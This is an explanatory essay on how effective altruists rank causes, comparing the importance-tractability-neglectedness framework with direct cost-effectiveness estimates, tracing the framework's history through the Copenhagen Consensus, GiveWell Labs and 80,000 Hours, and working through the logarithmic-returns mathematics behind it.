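# Ranking causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness, or by direct cost-effectiveness estimates

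## What does it mean to rank causes, and what are the two ways of doing it?

Cause prioritisation is the practice of comparing whole problems, such as malaria, factory farming or the risk of an engineered pandemic, to decide which most deserves the next dollar or the next year of someone's work. It is a central activity of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with limited money and time. They have used two main methods. The first, called the ITN framework, is to judge each problem by its importance, tractability and neglectedness, which mean roughly how big it is, how solvable it is and how little others are doing about it. The second is to estimate directly how much good an extra sum of money or an extra worker would do. The two methods can rank the same problems in opposite orders.

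Seven organisations recur in the debate. GiveWell evaluates programmes in global health and poverty and directs donors' money to the ones it finds most cost-effective. Coefficient Giving is a large philanthropic funder that began as GiveWell Labs, a GiveWell project, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. 80,000 Hours gives career advice, and since April 2025 has concentrated on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of what they make from selling their companies. Rethink Priorities does research, including building models for comparing causes. Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, looks for promising ideas for new charities and trains people to found them. Animal Charity Evaluators recommends charities that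 help animals.

### Why start with the problem?

In this usage, a cause is a problem or a group of related opportunities to do good that a funder or worker can choose as a whole. Malaria is a cause, while handing out bed nets is an intervention, meaning one way of working on malaria. How broadly to define a cause is partly a matter of convenience, since someone could just as well treat global health as the cause and malaria as part of it.

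Most people start with a charity they have heard of or a job they have seen advertised, without first comparing causes. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* describes philanthropists who choose a field because of an inspiring teacher or a relative's illness, and only then start to work carefully, consulting experts and vetting grantees. The funder thinks they should put more of that care into choosing the cause, which it regards as the most important decision a philanthropist makes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* makes the equivalent claim about careers, that the choice of problem "may be the single biggest determinant" of a person's social impact.

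Both claims depend on an extra dollar or person being able to do much more good on some problems than on others. 80,000 Hours thinks that work on the most pressing problems can be 100 to 1,000 times more valuable, on average over the possible outcomes, than work on familiar causes such as education in rich countries. Nobody has measured that gap, and much of it comes from problems that could affect the entire future of humanity. Smaller mismatches are easier to document. Cancer kills about eight times as many people as tuberculosis but, by Coefficient Giving's figures, attracts about a hundred times as much research money (over $80 billion a year against $800 million), or roughly twelve times as much per death.

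Ranking causes is also practical, because switching causes takes a lot of time and money. Coefficient Giving hires a specialist to lead each of its funds and commits money for several years, and a worker may take just as long to learn a field. Neither can inspect every charity or vacancy in the world beforehand, so they have to roughly sort their options by problem early on.

But interventions within a single cause also differ enormously, which weakens this argument. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Scared Straight, an American programme that showed young offenders life in jail and probably made them commit more crimes. A Washington State research institute estimated that it did more than $200 of harm for every $1 spent. A donor with excellent reasons for choosing youth crime would still have done better to keep the money than to fund Scared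 Straight. 80,000 Hours also grants that a job which suits someone better may multiply that person's impact by 100, which equals the low end of its estimated gap between problems. A ranking of causes is therefore a guide to where to look first, and the choice of intervention and job still has to be made.

### The next dollar, and what it buys

GiveWell (2017) calls a programme cost-effective if it saves or improves lives as much as possible for as little money as possible. Cost-effectiveness can be average or marginal. Average cost-effectiveness is the good done per dollar or worker so far, and marginal cost-effectiveness is the good done by the next dollar or worker. Suppose the first million dollars spent on a disease saves 1,000 lives and the second million saves 300. The programme has saved a life for about $1,540 on average, but the second million saved lives at about $3,330 each, and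 the third will probably do worse. A donor deciding where to give now needs the marginal figure, because their money would be part of the third million.

Economists call the falling yield in this example diminishing returns. 80,000 Hours illustrates it with Malaria Consortium, a charity that first sends treatments to the regions where malaria is most common and medicine scarcest. As it raises more money, it has to move on to places with less malaria, where the same treatments save fewer lives. Returns can also fall over time. In the 2000s, wider childhood vaccination in sub-Saharan Africa would have saved a life for about $300 in today's money. Large funders have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now cost around $3,000 per life. 80,000 Hours says returns can rise while a field has fewer than a hundred people in it, though it expects them to diminish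 in broad areas.

Lives saved are a poor measure for conditions that mostly disable people, so health economists count disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. Dying ten years early counts as ten DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health counts as two. A programme that prevents such losses "averts" DALYs. The world lost 2.80 billion DALYs in 2023, according to *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, part of a long-running international effort to measure the harm from every major disease.

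### Malaria and diabetes by the three criteria

To choose between malaria and diabetes, an assessor using the ITN framework needs facts about each problem as a whole. *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025), the World Health Organization's summary of its annual malaria report, gives these facts for malaria, and the International Diabetes Federation's *IDF Atlas 11th Edition 2025 Global Factsheet* (2025) gives them for diabetes.

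| In 2024 | Malaria | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 282 million cases | 589 million adults living with it |
| Deaths | 610,000 | 3.4 million |
| Money spent | $3.9 billion | $1,015 billion |
| Money spent per death | about $6,400 | about $300,000 |

Diabetes ranks higher on importance, with more than five times as many deaths as malaria. Counting in DALYs would narrow the gap, because malaria mostly kills children under five, who each lose far more years of life. Malaria is far more neglected, since the world spends about 260 times as much on diabetes, though the comparison is loose because most of that money pays for the care of people who already have the disease. Tractability is a matter of judgment. Malaria has cheap, well-tested tools, including nets, preventive medicines and now vaccines, and WHO credits the newer ones with helping to prevent a million deaths in 2024,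 but resistance to drugs and insecticides is spreading. Diabetes requires lifelong treatment, and the International Diabetes Federation estimates that 43% of adults with diabetes do not know they have it.

Malaria therefore looks better on two criteria and diabetes on one, which doesn't settle which should rank higher. According to Effective Altruism Concepts, a reference site, the informal version of the framework can rank two causes only when one scores higher on all three criteria. Lead poisoning is an easier case because it does well on all three. It causes over 1.5 million deaths a year, and according to Coefficient Giving it used to receive only $10–15 million of annual philanthropic funding, about a hundredth of what went to several diseases with similar burdens. It also responds to cheap measures. After the authorities in Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, blood lead levels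 fell by roughly 30%.

To compare malaria and diabetes, an assessor needs some way to trade one criterion against another. 80,000 Hours treats the three criteria as factors that roughly multiply together, based on a formal equation. If the two diseases were equally solvable, malaria's advantage in neglectedness would far outweigh diabetes's advantage in size, and malaria would score nearly 50 times higher using the figures in the table. I think most people who use the criteria would choose malaria without doing the multiplication.

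### The same two diseases by direct estimate

The other method is to estimate directly what an extra million dollars would achieve. For malaria, at $3,000 per life, it would save about 330 lives. Calculating such a figure requires the cost of protecting one more child and the chance that the child would otherwise have died, but not the worldwide death toll or the $3.9 billion. GiveWell, which has two malaria programmes among its four top ones, treats its estimates as the most important input into its grants but still considers the numbers "extremely rough".

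A million dollars of extra diabetes treatment would add about a millionth to what the world already spends, but an assessor can look for a better use of the money. In *Deep Report on Diabetes*, written for the research and grantmaking organisation CEARCH, Joel Tan looked at campaigns for taxes on sugary drinks. Tan gives a campaign a 9% chance of getting a tax passed. A 20% tax would cut consumption of the drinks by 12%, and ending consumption altogether would cut diabetes by 3%. If the effect is proportional, a successful campaign removes about 0.36% of a country's diabetes. That is a small share, but a campaign costs little and a tax covers the whole country. Tan also counts benefits to the heart and the economy, and favours the countries where a tax would do most good. Tan estimates that the campaigns avert 40,422 DALYs per $100,000, or about $2.50 for each year of healthy life, which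 would make them around 50 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities.

If that rate held for a full million, spending the money on diabetes would buy about 400,000 healthy years. The 330 lives saved from malaria would add up to about 20,000 years, even at sixty years each, so diabetes now ranks far ahead.

Part of this reversal comes from the kind of work being compared rather than the diseases. The malaria figure is for delivering medicine, while the diabetes figure is for lobbying, where a small budget can occasionally change government policy. A fairer test would compare soda-tax campaigns with campaigns for more public spending on malaria. The diabetes figure is also open to dispute. CEARCH had asked a handful of people how much they would mind losing sugary drinks, and their answer was equivalent to losing a thousandth of a healthy year per person each year. Two readers of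 an earlier version applied that answer to the whole world. One calculated that a global ban would do harm equivalent to losing 8.1 million healthy years annually and save about 3.5 million from diabetes, so the policy would do net harm. Tan acknowledged a mistake in the original adjustment but did not accept the conclusion, pointing to benefits the readers had left out. In the current version, the estimated loss of freedom is 0.4% of the health benefit.

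Both methods are meant to identify cost-effective causes. Coefficient Giving describes the three criteria as "proximate metrics" for cost-effectiveness, and it uses both methods in turn. It screens causes by the criteria, then investigates whether a promising one offers enough grants above its funding bar, the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness it will fund. Coefficient Giving's *Cost-Effectiveness* sets that bar at roughly one year of healthy life per $50, with other benefits converted into a common unit. The funder then tries to shift money between causes until the last dollar does about as much good in each.

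### What would make a ranking reliable?

A ranking can be reliable in at least four senses. It is *accurate* if it matches what later and better evidence shows. It has *agreement* if independent assessors arrive at the same order. It is *stable* if it stays the same when definitions change slightly, such as where one problem ends and the next begins. It is *useful* if the people who follow it make better choices than they would have without it.

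A ranking can have some of these properties and lack others. Assessors who ranked diseases alphabetically would agree perfectly, but they would put diabetes above malaria regardless of which mattered more. Agreement also means less when assessors learn from one another. 80,000 Hours draws on research and advice from Coefficient Giving, among others, so similarities between their priorities are weaker evidence than if the two had worked independently.

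How neglected a cause looks can depend on how broadly it is defined, as diabetes shows. Pakistan has 34.5 million adults with the disease and the United States 38.5 million, but the International Diabetes Federation puts spending per person at $79 in Pakistan and $10,497 in the United States. An assessor who lists diabetes as one cause will find it crowded, while one who lists diabetes in Pakistan separately will not find that cause crowded.

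A cost-effectiveness estimate can be useful even when it contains large errors. In April 2023 CEARCH estimated that campaigns for soda taxes, together with food labelling and a media campaign, would avert 11,036 DALYs per $100,000, making them about 20 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. The later figure for soda taxes is nearly four times higher, but a donor choosing between diabetes and those charities would have received the same advice both times. GiveWell designs its own estimates mainly to establish whether a programme clears its bar, which was six times the value of giving cash to very poor people in May 2026, and doesn't intend them to distinguish between programmes above that bar. A small error can still change the decision when a programme is close to the bar.

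Most people probably have accuracy in mind, but we can seldom observe it. Better evidence sometimes arrives. GiveWell now thinks that the main cash-transfer programme of the charity GiveDirectly is three to four times more cost-effective than it had believed, but that corrected the estimate for only one programme. To check a ranking of causes, someone would have to know what the same money would have done in the causes that never received it. Work to prevent catastrophes is even harder to check, because a decade without an engineered pandemic looks the same whether the work succeeded or there was nothing to prevent.

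Some of the disagreement comes from differences in worldview rather than evidence. 80,000 Hours is "pretty sure" that its ordering is wrong in at least some ways, and it traces much of that ordering to its worldview. If it gave up its assumptions about AI, catastrophic risk, future generations and long shots, and also stopped counting animals' interests, global health might be its top problem.

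## Where did the three criteria come from, and why were they preferred to calculation?

Calculation came before the three criteria. In 2004, seven years before GiveWell Labs existed, the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg asked eight economists to rank solutions to the world's problems by benefit per dollar, in a project called the Copenhagen Consensus. When 80,000 Hours developed its own framework in 2013, it studied how Lomborg's panel worked and referred readers to the results, but advised them not to begin with a calculation. GiveWell had already argued the same.

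### The Copenhagen Consensus

The Copenhagen Consensus panel of eight economists had to say how governments could best advance global welfare, especially in developing countries, with an extra $50 billion. The panel first cut a long list of global problems down to ten, including hunger, civil conflict and climate change. For each problem, one specialist wrote a paper proposing solutions and two others criticised it. The economists spent a week in Copenhagen hearing from all thirty specialists, and then each ranked the proposals. The Copenhagen Consensus published the median of the eight rankings.

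Panel member Nancy Stokey explains in *Giving Aid Effectively* (2006) that a project that costs $10 million and brings $200 million of benefits has a benefit-cost ratio of 20, so it should get money before one that costs the same and brings $120 million. Lomborg's centre repeated the exercise in 2008 and 2012 with an imaginary budget of $75 billion. The table shows the top four solutions each time. The 2008 results come from the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Copenhagen Consensus 2008* (2008), and the 2012 results come from the centre's *Outcome*.

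| Rank | 2004 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Control of HIV/AIDS | Vitamin A and zinc for children | Nutrition package for young children |
| 2 | Vitamins and minerals for malnourished people | A world trade deal (the Doha round) | Subsidy for malaria drugs |
| 3 | Free trade | Iron fortification and iodised salt | Childhood immunisation |
| 4 | Malaria control | Childhood immunisation | Deworming of schoolchildren |

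Nutrition did well every time, and the winner in 2008 would have cost only $60 million a year. HIV prevention fell from first place to nineteenth in 2008, which Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* attributes to progress since 2004. A ranking based on what extra money would do should change this way as other funders step in.

The numbers were very rough. Only about half of the thirty or so serious proposals in 2004 came with a ratio, and Stokey writes that none of the ratios was accurate. The ratios depended heavily on how the specialists valued a year of life. Many used average annual income in the region, around $1,000, but the panel thought this far too low and settled on about five times as much, which favoured health projects. For climate change, the discount rate mattered even more. This is the percentage by which economists reduce the value of a benefit for each year it is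 delayed. A global emissions tax was estimated to produce $2.10 of benefits per dollar at a rate of zero, but only 30 cents at 3%. Most of the panel used 5%, and the climate proposals came last.

Each economist used judgment to adjust the ratios before ranking. Stokey says that if the figures had been accurate, the panel and its week of discussions would have been unnecessary.

The panel believed that civil wars cost even more than people generally assume, but it had too little evidence that the proposals for preventing them would work, so it ranked none of them. It also left the proposals on education and financial stability unranked. The panel counted the economic costs that would follow a policy's adoption but ignored the political difficulty of getting it adopted. This matters a lot for free trade, because a philanthropist can only fund a campaign for it, and the ranking gave no indication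 of how likely a campaign was to succeed.

The project may still have influenced spending. Lomborg (2013) reports in *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place* that Denmark's government spent millions more on HIV/AIDS after the 2004 ranking.

### GiveWell Labs looks for causes

In August 2011, GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* criticized donors who justified their choices with explicit formulas for expected value. Expected value is the average good a gift would do across all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. GiveWell preferred strong evidence to a high estimate and gave intuition a large role. Its staff soon became more cautious after finding what GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry* calls "major problems" in a prominent source of estimates for aid.

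GiveWell Labs began three weeks after the August post. Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, were setting up a foundation called Good Ventures and had gone to GiveWell for advice. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our History*, GiveWell Labs grew out of that meeting and the question of what someone with millions or even billions of dollars should fund. Until then GiveWell had looked for charities that could use almost any amount of money well, in a few fields it had chosen. In *Announcing GiveWell Labs*, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2011) committed about a quarter of the organization's research time to considering giving opportunities of any kind in any sector, with at least $1 million to spend on them.

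GiveWell Labs began by looking for projects, using criteria quite different from the later three. In *GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2011) wanted projects that might go extremely well or were very likely to do some good, that were run by people he trusted or had results he could check, and that would not happen without GiveWell's money. Only the last requirement resembles neglectedness. He also said that estimating every project's expected good and ranking projects by it was not a good way to maximise the good actually done.

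The shift to causes came in two posts in May 2012. In the first, on the GiveWell blog, Karnofsky complained that most large foundations chose their causes "from the heart", and listed four qualities of a good cause:

- a large gap between the world as it is and as it could be
- a reason why markets, governments and local philanthropy would not close the gap
- a shortage of other strong philanthropists
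- good results from the strong philanthropists already there

Half of this list is about neglect. No item is directly about solvability, though good results from other funders would be a sign of it. The last two items can conflict. Karnofsky mentions a philanthropist who stayed out of global health because the Gates Foundation was probably finding most of the best opportunities. He thought this was partly right, but that good work by one funder could also mean there was room for another.

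The second post, *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes* (Karnofsky, 2012), reduced the method to "potential impact" and "underinvestment by other philanthropists". Karnofsky knew of no established philanthropist who explicitly compared causes this way. Among 82 foundations GiveWell had examined, two worked on nuclear proliferation, one on biological threats, and none on any other potential global catastrophe apart from climate change. Karnofsky made catastrophic risks a priority, along with global health, scientific research and efforts to improve academics' incentives. He passed over education in rich countries, where many foundations were already working and progress seemed slow.

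Tractability became a criterion a year later. In *Refining the Goals of GiveWell Labs*, Karnofsky (2013) proposed asking, for every cause, what the problem is, what could be done about it and who else is working on it. He was looking for causes with unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. The entry *ITN framework* on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, dates the framework to around 2013 and credits Karnofsky.

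By then Karnofsky had stopped trying to judge projects one at a time. When GiveWell considered funding the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, its staff already knew the group's work well but still had to survey who else funded such work before they could assess it. GiveWell Labs therefore planned to spend around 20 hours on each of many causes, and about three months on the most promising. In 20 hours a researcher can learn a fair amount about how many people a problem affects and who funds work on it, but building a reliable model of what the best grants would achieve takes far longer.

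### Printers, formulas and intuition

GiveWell's *Passive vs. rational vs. quantified* (2013) argues against relying on calculation by comparing choosing a charity to buying a printer. A sensible buyer lists the price, speed and size of several printers, reads reviews, asks friends and weighs it all up without a formula. A buyer who insists on quantifying everything would convert each fact into dollars, including the desk space and the hours lost to repairs, and buy the printer with the highest total. GiveWell objects that the conversions involve so much guesswork that solid information gets lost. For example, the buyer knows that a printer is bulky but has to guess what the space is worth. One mistake or missing factor can also make the final answer completely wrong, even if the rest of the analysis is sound.

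Carl Shulman objected in the comments that people often do better when they feed their intuitive judgments into a formula than when they look at data and let intuition decide. He cited forecasting tournaments in which formulas that combined many people's predictions beat the individual forecasters. Karnofsky replied that pooling many people's judgments is very different from weighing up one person's beliefs. He agreed that a formula can often beat intuition when there are enough past results to calibrate it, but doubted that an uncalibrated one would.

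This is a fair answer to Shulman, but it also weakens the case for judgment. People comparing causes rarely find out how much good a grant did, so they have little to calibrate their intuition on either. Nick Beckstead similarly argued that people know from experience whether a printer works, so the example makes informal judgment look better than it would for charity. He also asked why people couldn't consult widely before calculating a figure. Karnofsky agreed that they could, and said he had deliberately picked an example in which quantifying looks plainly worse, to make the contrast clear. He maintained that an hour of research improves decisions more when it isn't spent on converting everything to one unit, but the post has no test of this.

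Another reader defended back-of-the-envelope calculations because options often differ by a factor of ten or more, so even a crude figure can be useful. The reader cited an estimate that open borders would double world GDP. Karnofsky accepted such calculations as one input among several. Seven weeks later, Karnofsky (2013), in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)*, named looser immigration rules as a candidate for deeper work, and said the initial interest came from research suggesting "extraordinarily high potential benefits". Estimates were therefore already influencing which causes GiveWell considered important.

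The same update shows how loosely GiveWell applied its criteria. Malaria control was on the list despite being relatively well funded, because Karnofsky thought extra money for bed nets could still do a lot of good. Factory farming was also listed, although in 2012 he had given animal welfare a low priority because GiveWell's staff were mainly interested in helping people. Its place now depended on how much weight one gave to animals, which the three criteria couldn't settle.

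### 80,000 Hours turns the questions into a checklist

In December 2013, 80,000 Hours' *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* advised people choosing careers to look for causes that are "important", "tractable" and "uncrowded", and credited GiveWell Labs with the names. A perpetual motion machine would be extremely important but is not tractable, because nobody can build one. CPR is crowded when a paramedic is already there, so someone who pushes the paramedic aside to perform it achieves nothing.

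80,000 Hours gave several reasons for not starting with an estimate of expected value. There was very little data on what extra resources would achieve in different causes, so a detailed estimate would take a long time and might be pointless. People who build a model too early can overlook whatever is hard to quantify. They may also leave out an important factor or combine the factors wrongly, which 80,000 Hours calls model error. A detailed model is also hard to communicate, so others are less able to check and improve it. 80,000 Hours preferred to collect several partly independent pieces of evidence, so that a mistake in one would not ruin the conclusion.

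The shortage of data is a weaker reason for preferring the criteria than it looks. Readers were supposed to judge a cause's tractability by looking for trials, well-supported theory or a track record of success, and they would want much the same evidence to estimate cost-effectiveness. Without it, they would have to guess under either method. The worry about model error is more convincing, because someone comparing two causes on a checklist can notice that one answer looks odd and discount it.

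But 80,000 Hours advised only against *starting* with a calculation. Its checklist had a fourth heading, for the overall ratio of benefits to costs, and it told readers to consult existing analyses from the Copenhagen Consensus and academic economists. It told them to compare causes in words first, then put numbers on each factor. It suggested that those who wanted to go deeper consider building a cost-effectiveness model and use it to inform their judgment, while watching for errors.

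### How the checklist became standard

GiveWell took longer to settle on the criteria than the people who borrowed them. In April 2014, GiveWell's *Current Research Priorities* (2014) still said that GiveWell Labs had not "fully committed to specific criteria". After GiveWell Labs became the Open Philanthropy Project that August, GiveWell's *Criteria and Summary of Process* (2014) described a search for issues that seemed "underinvested in" relative to their importance and tractability.

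Around 2015 Open Philanthropy published ratings of 24 causes, mostly in American policy, for importance, tractability and crowdedness. It used words such as "high" and "moderate" instead of numbers, and for 20 of the 24 it described tractability as "highly uncertain". Criminal justice reform was an exception. Open Philanthropy rated it only moderately important, but saw an unusual window of opportunity and hired someone to work on it full-time. It made immigration a priority because it rated the cause very important and hardly crowded, even though progress looked unlikely. It did not prioritise climate change, which it considered important but crowded.

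In June 2016 Dickens called the three criteria "commonly-used" in *Evaluation Frameworks* (2016), a post that went on to criticise them. By then 80,000 Hours had begun to treat them as factors in an equation that the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt had developed in late 2014. It also covered them in a chapter of its career guide, where it called them scale, neglectedness and solvability. In 2018 the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, presented them to a much larger audience in a TED talk.

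The three criteria probably owe much of this success to being easy to communicate. Anyone can remember three words and apply them to a new problem in an evening, whereas the first Copenhagen Consensus needed thirty specialists and a week of meetings. The advice to follow up with numbers seems to have caught on less. Thing of Things' *Effective Altruism*, an introduction for newcomers, calls the framework one of the movement's most distinctive features. It says the framework is really an equation, but that "very few people actually try to solve the equation".

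## How does the three-factor formula work, and what must be true for it to hold?

The formal version of the framework needs only multiplication. It turns each criterion into a ratio, which the EA Forum entry gives as follows:

- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar or worker

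When the three ratios are multiplied, "percentage of the problem solved" cancels because it is at the bottom of the first and the top of the second. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels in the same way, leaving good done per extra dollar, which is marginal cost-effectiveness. The cancelling makes the product correct by definition, provided that all three ratios refer to the same problem and the same kind of resource. Mistakes come from the numbers people put into the ratios and the shortcuts they use to find them. Some critics think the cancelling also makes the factors pointless.

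### Where the equation came from

Cotton-Barratt (2014) reached the equation while asking how much extra research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* treats research as a search for one solution that extra money could bring forward. In the model, an extra dollar has a k/z chance of producing the solution this year, where z is the total spent so far and k is a constant. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, the dollar's expected benefit is kB/z. Cotton-Barratt matched B to scale, 1/z to neglectedness and k to tractability, and took the match as some evidence for the three criteria, since the model had not been built to reproduce them. The evidence is modest, because the assumed chance of success already included the 1/z.

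A second version allows for other funders. It divides B by their annual spending and replaces k with p/ln(y/z), where z is total spending so far and p is the chance of success by the time that total reaches y. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt guessed $5 billion of annual spending, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world has spent 100 times as much as it has so far. The natural logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so an extra dollar is worth 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ (5 × 4.6), or about $22. This assumes that the extra dollar doesn't change what others give, that their spending grows at a steady rate, and that the solution arrives all at once. Cotton-Barratt expected that in most cases such assumptions would throw the answer off by no more than a factor of two or three.

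In a later talk, Cotton-Barratt (2016) gave the general form using calculus. Let R be the resources going to a problem, s(R) the share of it they solve, and V the good done by solving all of it. If each percentage point is worth the same, the next dollar does V × s′(R) of good, where s′(R) is the slope of the curve at the current level of spending. Multiplying and dividing by R gives

V × s′(R) = V × [R × s′(R)] × 1/R

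The terms on the right-hand side of the formula are importance, tractability and neglectedness. Cotton-Barratt called splitting the slope into these terms "mathematically trivial" but defended it, arguing that they are easier to interpret and measure than the slope.

The talk measured progress in relative terms, so that going from 20% solved to 22% counts as a 10% improvement, whereas the equation above counts it as two percentage points. *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022) explains that either measure works if importance uses the same one. The assumption that every percentage point is worth the same is less safe. The last 1% of an infectious disease may be worth far more than the first, because eradication means nobody has to keep vaccinating against it.

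### Two problems worked through

Few people can estimate a slope, so in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (2017), 80,000 Hours replaced its qualitative score for solvability with a more concrete question: what percentage of the problem would doubling the resources solve? Here is the calculation for two invented problems.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy years lost annually | 50 million | 5 million |
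| Money spent annually | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Share a doubling would solve | 10% | 10% |
| Increase from an extra $1 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| Share the extra $1 million solves | 0.01% | 1% |
| Healthy years gained | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost per healthy year | $200 | $20 |

A is ten times as big as B, but it already receives a hundred times as much money, so a donor does ten times as much good by giving to B. The fifth row uses a straight-line approximation, in which a 10% increase in funding solves 1% of the problem if a 100% increase solves 10%. This is only right if the money at the start of the doubling achieves as much as the money at the end.

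If returns diminish, early money achieves more. Suppose every doubling of spending solves 10% of the problem, however much people have already spent. The extra million then buys a healthy year for about $139 in A and $14.50 in B. Both costs fall by nearly the same proportion, so B keeps almost all of its advantage.

B stays ahead until its budget reaches $100 million, ten times its present size. By then donors would have solved another third of it, and the next dollar would do equal good in either problem. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes a problem's marginal priority (whether the next dollar should go to it) from its absolute priority (how much the world should spend on it in total). B has the higher marginal priority, but A has the higher absolute priority because its ideal budget is ten times B's. Cotton-Barratt uses the same distinction to argue that climate change is not a high priority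 for an extra dollar, without implying that the world should spend little on it.

### Why would returns be logarithmic?

Returns are logarithmic when each doubling of resources solves the same share of a problem. Going from $20 million to $40 million then achieves as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, but costs twice as much. The next dollar achieves half as much whenever the budget doubles, and a tenth as much when the budget grows tenfold.

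The three factors separate most neatly when s(R) is a × ln(R) plus a constant. The slope of s(R) is then a/R, so the tractability term R × s′(R) equals a no matter how much people spend. Neglectedness therefore accounts for the whole effect of past spending. An assessor can judge how solvable the problem is once, and afterwards only update the budget.

One reason to expect this pattern is uncertainty about what a solution will cost. Cotton-Barratt considers problems, such as answering a research question, that remain wholly unsolved until spending reaches some level and are then solved completely. Suppose a funder thinks the answer could cost anything from $1 million to $10 billion and has no idea of the order of magnitude. The funder might give each of the four tenfold steps in that range a 25% chance of containing the true cost. Each doubling of spending within the range then has about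 a 7.5% chance of solving the problem, whether it adds $1 million or $1 billion. The returns are logarithmic only in expectation, because the spending actually achieves nothing until the problem is solved.

Another reason applies to whole fields of separate problems. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the problems' difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and that no single discovery dwarfs the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold increase in difficulty yields roughly as many solutions as the last but takes ten times the resources.

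The logarithmic pattern holds fairly well even when researchers choose their work less sensibly. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the one before, in which researchers work on all of them at once. Under logarithmic returns, the yield after 1,000 units of work should be a fifth of the yield after 200 units, and in the model it was about a quarter. The fit was worse near the end of the field, where doubling the work to 2,000 units cut the yield by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2.

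Research does seem to get harder. Scannell reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per dollar of research, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* found falling research productivity in more than 85% of the firms it sampled, with an average decline of around 10% a year. These declines are good evidence of diminishing returns, but they don't establish that the returns are logarithmic. *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* comes closer, using publication data on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics that fitted a logarithmic law except in the early phases of each discipline. The law may therefore be a poor fit for the most neglected causes, which are often fields in their early phases.

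Returns can also diminish more gently than logarithmically. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy in 2021 modelled GiveWell's grants on a curve where ten times the money cuts the value of the next dollar by a factor of about 2.4. If two otherwise identical causes differ a hundredfold in funding, the next dollar is a hundred times as valuable in the less funded one under logarithmic returns, but less than six times as valuable on the gentler curve. Open Philanthropy still tends to assume logarithmic returns for grantmaking by default. In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt suggested that a gentler curve may suit areas with a great many mediocre ways to spend money, but he still leaned towards the logarithmic model for research breakthroughs.

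Some problems have no diminishing returns. A reader of 80,000 Hours' 2017 changes gave the example of a drug known to cost $1 billion to develop. After $1 million has been spent, doubling that amount pays for another 0.1% of the drug's development. After $10 million, doubling pays for another 1%. Tractability has risen tenfold and neglectedness has fallen tenfold, so their product is unchanged, as it should be. The formula still works, but anyone who updated neglectedness and kept the old tractability score would wrongly conclude that the drug had become a worse investment.

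### Do problems differ much in tractability?

If returns are logarithmic, most problems may differ much less in tractability than in size. Thomas Kwa wrote *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) in response to people who accept that one cause is 300 times bigger than another but defend the smaller one by saying it might be 100 times more tractable.

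Kwa starts from a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved by one doubling of resources. A problem ten times less tractable has a 1% chance per doubling, so reaching a 10% chance would take ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources. Kwa thinks that most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that, and that a thousandfold effort would have given humanity much better odds of starting a Mars colony or proving the Riemann hypothesis, which was still unproved in 2022. A single doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, but big, neglected problems of that kind are rare. Most problems worth considering should therefore fall between 1% and 100% per doubling.

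Cotton-Barratt's fusion formula also supports this. Its tractability term is p/ln(y/z), so if fusion would take 10,000 times today's total spending instead of 100 times, it becomes only half as tractable. This low sensitivity is useful because the amount of work a problem needs is usually the hardest thing to guess.

Kwa allows three kinds of exception: problems that may be impossible, problems that nobody knows how to begin, and problems whose returns aren't logarithmic. Teleportation is an example of the first two. For the third, Kwa gives the example of a heap of rubbish in a back garden, where the cost of removal is roughly proportional to the amount removed. A commenter added the COVID-19 vaccine, on which nobody had spent anything when the virus emerged. Raising the budget from $1 million to $2 million would have had no appreciable chance of getting a vaccine made and distributed to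 billions of people, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have had one. The commenter called logarithmic returns "an ignorance prior", meaning an assumption to use only until something is known about the structure of the problem.

Other readers challenged the argument. One imagined a school student facing mathematics problems that would take anywhere from 10 hours to more than 100,000, a range of four orders of magnitude, or only two excluding the very easy and very hard ones. Another asked whether a student who has already spent 100 hours on a problem without success really has more than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100 hours. The discussion didn't settle this. The chance is probably above 1% if the student can learn new methods, but it may not be if they have already tried every known method.

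A more damaging objection came from someone who had investigated adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and dropped it because they could find no organisations working on it. Doubling a tiny budget achieves little if there is no organisation to spend the money. A very low budget can also mean that others have tried to help and hit an obstacle, such as restrictions on foreign funding. If so, tractability will tend to be low where neglectedness is highest.

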